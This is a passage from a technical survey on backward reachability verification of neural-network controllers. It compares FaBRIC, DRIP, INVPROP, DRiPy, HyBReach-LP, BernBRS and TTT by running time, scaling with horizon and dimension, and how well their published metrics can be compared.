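In this arrangement, the backward sets do not depend on X₀, so an engineer can reuse them for a different initial set. One chain of m backward steps also covers every collision time from k + 1 to N, which time-matched domains do not allow. However, the forward analysis does not tighten the backward bounds.

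Like earlier backward methods, FaBRIC requires runs to stay inside the operating region, but only from step k until the collision. The published description of Unicycle limits the speed to between −1 and 1 but starts the car at about 1.5. This does not matter if the car has slowed to within that range by step k. The forward sets stop at step k, so they can be used to check the speed only at that step, and the remaining steps need a separate argument.

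The January FaBRe paper formally defined a backward set as the states that reach the target under every permitted disturbance. This is too narrow for obstacles, because a state is dangerous if any permitted disturbance can lead to a collision. Suppose a robot moves from p to p − 1 + ε, where ε can be anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. No starting point is certain to end in the obstacle [−0.25, 0.25], but a robot at p = 1 may hit it. The paper's optimisation problem includes such states because it lets the solver choose the disturbance. The March paper corrected the definition by separating states that may reach the target from states that must reach it.

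FaBRIC needs the second kind to prove that the system reaches a goal. The whole forward set F(k) must lie inside an under-approximation of the states that are certain to be in the goal m steps later. To find one, FaBRIC samples points from DRiPy's over-approximation, simulates them and fits a large box inside the convex hull of those that reach the goal. It accepts the box only if a forward analysis shows that every state in it reaches the goal, and otherwise tries a smaller one. These repeated forward analyses can make the reach check much slower than the avoid check.

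### Running times against forward analysis alone

Akinwande and colleagues compared FaBRIC with OvertPoly, the forward tool from the 2025 paper, which FaBRIC also uses for its own forward steps. One run of OvertPoly checks both properties, while FaBRIC needs a separate backward analysis for each. The times are in seconds:

| Benchmark | Controller | Forward alone, both properties | FaBRIC, avoid | FaBRIC, reach | FaBRIC, sum |
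|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | Small | 2.0 | 6.4 | 10.9 | 17.3 |
| TORA | Large | 3.3 | 8.9 | 16.7 | 25.6 |
| Unicycle | Small | 1,303 | 292 | 281 | 573 |
| Unicycle | Large | 2,928 | 409 | 385 | 793 |
| Attitude | Small | 6,980 | 4,001 | 8,365 | 12,366 |
| Attitude | Large | 7,223 | 4,182 | 10,659 | 14,841 |

FaBRIC was slower than forward analysis on TORA, where forward analysis took only a few seconds and the backward steps added more work than they saved. On Unicycle it was more than twice as fast, even when it checked both properties. On Attitude it saved about two fifths of the time for the avoid property alone, but checking both took around twice as long as forward analysis.

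A program that computed the forward sets once and used them for both checks could reduce the summed running times. It would not change the result for Attitude, because the reach check alone takes longer there than the complete forward analysis.

FaBRIC saved a surprising amount of time on Unicycle by replacing only three forward steps with backward ones. It used four symbolic forward runs of ten steps and one of seven, followed by three backward steps. In the 2025 paper, OvertPoly used five runs of ten steps for the same horizon. If the baseline here did the same, the first 40 steps were identical in both methods, and the final ten-step run must have taken more than 1,000 of the baseline's 1,303 seconds with the small controller. FaBRIC's saving would then come from replacing that run with a seven-step run and three backward steps.

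Some of this saving might be possible without backward analysis. A symbolic run becomes harder as it includes more steps, so splitting the last ten forward steps into runs of seven and three could also be faster, although the sets might be looser. The paper does not report this comparison, which would show how much of the saving comes from going backward and how much from using shorter runs.

Akinwande and colleagues divided each horizon by hand. They used 15 forward and 5 backward steps for TORA, 47 and 3 for Unicycle, and 8 and 2 for Attitude. They expected backward steps to require more computation than forward ones, so they made at least three quarters of the steps in each horizon forward. They did not test how much this choice affects the computation times, and left an automatic method to future work. An engineer with a new system would have to find a good division by trial and error,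 and the reported times do not include that search.

Forward analysis has also become faster since these experiments. In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues reported that CLIPPER verified the ARCH competition's version of Unicycle in 79 seconds, compared with 3,941 seconds for OvertPoly. This is a 50-fold speed-up, while FaBRIC's largest was about sevenfold. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the controllers and properties differ and CLIPPER runs on a graphics processor. CLIPPER could also carry out the forward part of a split horizon, but the faster the forward analysis is, the less time backward steps can save.

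## How computation grows with horizon, dimension and depth

None of the experiments with DRIP, INVPROP or DRiPy went beyond six state variables or ten backward steps. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) attributes the limited scaling of such analyses mainly to the strong nonlinearity of neural networks. But even for a fixed controller, computation can grow exponentially with the number of state variables or time steps, depending on how a method represents sets.

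### Cells and linear programs

HyBReach-LP solves two linear programs per state variable for each cell at every time step. With n state variables, r cells and N steps, that makes

2·n·r·N

programs. The difficulty lies in r, because a uniform grid with five parts per axis has 5ⁿ cells. For the quadrotor's six state variables, this gives 15,625 cells and, over six steps, 1,125,000 programs. With twelve state variables, the same grid would have 244 million cells.

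Rober and colleagues measured how much time they could save on the quadrotor with better code and better-placed cells:

| Version of HyBReach-LP | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Uniform grid | 3,796 |
| Uniform grid, reusing the structure of each program | 2,064 |
| Uniform grid, also skipping programs that cannot change the result | 1,365 |
| Guided splitting into at most 750 cells, with both shortcuts | 28 |

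The two shortcuts together made the analysis 2.8 times faster, and guided splitting made it another 49 times faster. However, guided splitting only postpones the exponential growth. A limit of 750 cells allows about three parts per axis in six dimensions but fewer than two in twelve.

The programs also become larger as the horizon grows, because HyBReach-LP keeps the constraints of all later steps. Doubling both the variables and the constraints multiplies the work by about 5.7 under the worst-case bound that Everett and colleagues use for linear programs. For a fixed number of cells, the total work over a horizon of N steps then grows roughly as N to the power 3.5. This growth did not show over five steps of the double integrator, where HyBReach-LP was as fast as BReach-LP, whose programs stay the same size.

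### Half-spaces and vertices

DRIP replaces many of the linear programs with half-spaces, but the number of half-spaces can grow. Suppose the target is an n-dimensional box, which has 2n faces, and DRIP makes k passes per time step. It starts from another box with 2n faces, and each pass adds one half-space per face of the target. After one time step, the polytope has at most 2n(1 + k) faces.

This polytope is the target for the next step, where every pass can add 2n(1 + k) half-spaces to a new starting box. After N steps, the limit is

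2n(1 + k + k² + … + k^N)

Everett and colleagues bound the number of half-spaces at order k^N·n, where k is the number of passes per step, N the number of steps and n the number of state variables. For two state variables and five passes per step, the limit is 24 half-spaces after one step, 15,624 after five and about 49 million after ten.

Many of these half-spaces may be redundant. In the one-dimensional example, two steps with four passes each can produce 42 inequalities, but only two are needed, because an interval has two endpoints. Removing redundant inequalities does not loosen the set, but checking each one requires solving a linear program. Everett and colleagues found that they did not need to limit the growth for their systems.

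Vertices are a greater problem in higher dimensions. A polygon has as many vertices as sides, but a polytope with F faces in n dimensions can have on the order of F^⌊n/2⌋ vertices. With six state variables and five passes, the first step can give 72 half-spaces and up to 54,672 vertices. Even the starting box has 2ⁿ vertices, or 64 for six variables and more than a million for twenty.

DRIP has to find these vertices, and its enlarged network takes one weight per vertex as input. Everett and colleagues bound the computation time of the relaxation by the cube of the number of vertices, as if the whole network were that wide. This is probably too pessimistic, because the vertices enter only through one matrix, and multiplying by it takes time proportional to their number. Finding the vertices still takes a lot of computation.

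DRIP-HPoly avoids vertices at some cost in tightness, but its half-spaces can still multiply from step to step.

Putting a box around the final polytope of each time step, and using that box as the next target, keeps the number of half-spaces at or below 2n(1 + k) for any horizon. The disadvantage is the wrapping effect. For the double integrator with zero acceleration and a square target, boxing after every step gives a set six times too large after five steps. A fixed list of slanted directions would also keep the number of half-spaces from growing with the horizon and could fit the set better, but someone has to choose the directions.

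The size of an exact hybrid zonotope representation grows linearly with the horizon. In the method of Zhang and colleagues, each neuron adds six continuous variables, one binary variable and five constraints per time step, so a controller with 15 neurons adds 75 binary variables over five steps. But as *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems* (2023) notes, a hybrid zonotope with b binary variables is equivalent to a union of 2^b simpler sets. With 75 binary variables, that is about 4 × 10²² sets, many of which may be empty. The exponential computation remains, but it occurs in the solver that checks whether the set touches the initial states.

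### Depth in INVPROP

To tighten the neurons of one layer with the output constraint, INVPROP has to propagate a bound from the output through every layer. Tightening all L layers therefore means passing through about L² layers per round. Each step of the double integrator adds two layers, so the computation for a single set grows with the square of the number of steps.

Kotha and colleagues contrast this with a linear dependence on depth in traditional forward verification. The contrast holds for a verifier whose intermediate bounds take little computation. CROWN recomputes the bounds for every layer, so its computation also grows with the square of the depth. INVPROP's passes are about twice as long on average, because CROWN starts at the layer it is bounding and INVPROP starts at the output. INVPROP also repeats its passes for every gradient ascent step in every round.

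Reusing bounds from shorter horizons saves much of this work. Computing the double integrator's backprojection sets for every horizon from one to ten steps takes 1,650 layer crossings per round if INVPROP tightens all hidden layers afresh for each horizon. With reuse, it tightens only three layers for each added step, which reduces the total to 357, fewer than the 420 needed to compute the ten-step set alone from scratch.

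Kotha and colleagues also suggest applying output constraints only to layers near the output, so that computation grows in proportion to depth. They did this for the object detector but not for control, where it may loosen the bounds more. In an unrolled feedback loop, the late layers represent the last moves before the collision, while the early layers represent moves from a state about which little is known.

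In the two-step version of the one-dimensional example, if INVPROP tightens only the neuron for the second move, the neuron for the first keeps its range of [−3.5, 3.5] and the bound is [−0.5, 2.5]. Tightening both neurons brings the upper end close to its true value of 2. The two remedies also conflict, because reuse leaves only early layers to tighten.

### Integer programs in a refinement loop

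DRiPy solves two mixed-integer programs per state variable in each pass. Attitude has six state variables, so it requires 12 programs per pass and up to 120 over ten passes. If every program ran to its 900-second limit, one refined set would take 30 hours. The runs took less than 20 minutes, but the worst case is possible because a solver may have to examine 2^b combinations of b binary variables. A joint program for five steps has about five times as many binary variables as a program for one.

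As with HyBReach-MILP, a method that reaches the time limit shows its computational difficulty partly as a larger volume.

### Why the published figures are hard to compare

The final-step error used by Everett and colleagues is one less than the approximation ratio used by Kotha and colleagues, so INVPROP's ratio of 1.46 corresponds to an error of 0.46. Rober and colleagues also report an "error", but they divide by the area of the tightest box around the true set. For the double integrator with zero acceleration, ten steps before a square target, that box has an error of 0 by Rober and colleagues' definition and 10 by Everett and colleagues' definition.

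Comparing volumes across different dimensions is also misleading. A box that is 10% too long on every side has 1.21 times the true volume in two dimensions and 1.77 times in six. INVPROP's volume for the quadrotor covers three position variables, while DRiPy's volume for Attitude covers all six state variables, so we can't tell from these volumes which method is tighter.

A ratio also requires the volume of the true set, which researchers usually estimate by sampling. This becomes unreliable when the set occupies a tiny part of the state space. Out of a million evenly distributed samples from Attitude's operating region, only about 210 would fall inside DRiPy's refined bound, and fewer inside the true set. In tests by Akinwande and colleagues, BURNS, an earlier tool for under-approximations, had trouble finding states that reach the goal in Attitude, even with up to 50 million samples.

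Running times depend on the hardware. Rober and colleagues ran their linear experiments on a desktop processor from 2015. Kotha and colleagues ran their control experiments on two server CPUs. They describe INVPROP as GPU-accelerated, but used GPUs only for other benchmarks. Their speed-up over ReBReach-LP therefore does not come from a GPU, and the control times do not show how fast INVPROP would be on one.

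### DRIP against INVPROP

The most useful missing comparison is between DRIP and INVPROP. Kotha and colleagues left DRIP out of their ten-step test because it was numerically unstable. They report that INVPROP gave better bounds in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures.

Elsewhere in the paper, Kotha and colleagues describe the instability as a problem with many iterations. They don't explain its cause, but more iterations and more time steps both add half-spaces. Nearly parallel half-spaces meet at points that are very sensitive to rounding, so the search for vertices is a plausible cause. If the search misses a vertex, the relaxation covers too small a domain, and DRIP may discard a dangerous state. DRIP-HPoly does not need the vertices and might have remained stable for ten steps, but the paper reports no test of this.

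Later work has not settled the question. Akinwande and colleagues cite both methods but compare their over-approximations only with HyBReach-MILP. *BernBRS* describes INVPROP but tests the older method of Rober and colleagues. A five-step test on the double integrator, with the same controller and target, would avoid the horizon at which DRIP failed.

### Spending a fixed budget

Extra passes add the least computation over a single step. DRIP's 15 passes for the ground robot produce at most 64 half-spaces for each cell of the obstacle, while the same number of passes at each of five steps could produce about 3.3 million. Everett and colleagues measured a lower error with more passes for all three variants, except that the version with boxes stopped improving after five passes. It therefore makes sense to refine the first step thoroughly and check whether its set lies inside the obstacle,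 in which case no further steps are needed.

In the measurements, partitioning worked better when cells were placed selectively and when the target was split as well as the backreachable set. *BernBRS* can also work within a fixed number of pieces. It always processes the pieces with the largest estimated volume first and keeps any still unresolved at the end in the over-approximation, so the bound is valid whatever the budget.

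When *BernBRS* splits p neurons at once, it also limits the number of new pieces to 2p + 1. In one piece, all p neurons are in their middle ranges. Each neuron adds at most two more, in which it is the first to lie below or above its middle range. Dividing every neuron's range into low, middle and high parts would create 3^p combinations, so for five neurons *BernBRS* makes at most 11 pieces instead of 243.

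Another way to use the budget is to put more time steps into one program. Sidrane and Tumova (2024), in *TTT*, automated this choice with a heuristic for analyses that combine symbolic and concrete steps. The user gives a time budget, and the algorithm works in two phases:

1. It analyses one step from the initial set, then two steps jointly from the same set, then three, and so on. After each run, it estimates the time per step and checks whether it can afford a longer window and still finish the horizon.
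2. When it can't, it covers the remaining steps in windows no longer than the longest one it has completed, each starting from the set at the end of the window before.

The algorithm makes the later windows similar in length. If the horizon is 20 steps and the first phase reaches step six, the algorithm covers the remaining 14 steps in windows of five, five and four. Using windows of six, six and two could leave a loose final set.

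Sidrane and Tumova compared TTT with one-step analysis and with window lengths that earlier researchers had tuned by hand. These are the results for two controllers of a simulated car, where an error of 1 is perfect:

| Neurons in the controller | Method | Error by volume | Error by radius | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | One step at a time | 37.7 | 1.88 | 10.3 |
| 100 | Hand-tuned windows | 4.90 | 1.31 | 400 |
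| 100 | TTT | 3.89 | 1.28 | 117 |
| 200 | One step at a time | 37.9 | 1.85 | 11.1 |
| 200 | Hand-tuned windows | 5.29 | 1.30 | 378 |
| 200 | TTT | 4.43 | 1.29 | 131 |

TTT was about three times as fast as the hand-tuned windows and slightly tighter. It took 21% less time on a pendulum and 24% less on TORA, with similar error. For the smaller controller, the table shows that TTT reduced the error of one-step analysis almost tenfold when the sets are measured by volume, but only by about a third when the same sets are measured by radius.

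A larger budget does not always give TTT a tighter result. TTT can exceed its budget because it assumes that a window twice as long takes twice as long to analyse, whereas analysis time grows exponentially in the worst case. All the measurements are for forward analysis. Sidrane and Tumova state that the algorithm applies equally to backward analysis, but the savings may differ because a backward window has to begin with a much wider range of possible states and more unstable neurons.

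A tighter forward pass could narrow that range before the backward analysis begins. Each neuron it stabilizes removes a relaxation error from DRIP or INVPROP, or a binary variable from DRiPy. But if the forward sets apply to single time steps, the number of backward steps can grow with the square of the horizon, because each collision time needs its own chain of backward steps. The FaBRIC experiments do not show how much backward computation a tighter forward pass would save, because their forward sets did not narrow the backward domains.
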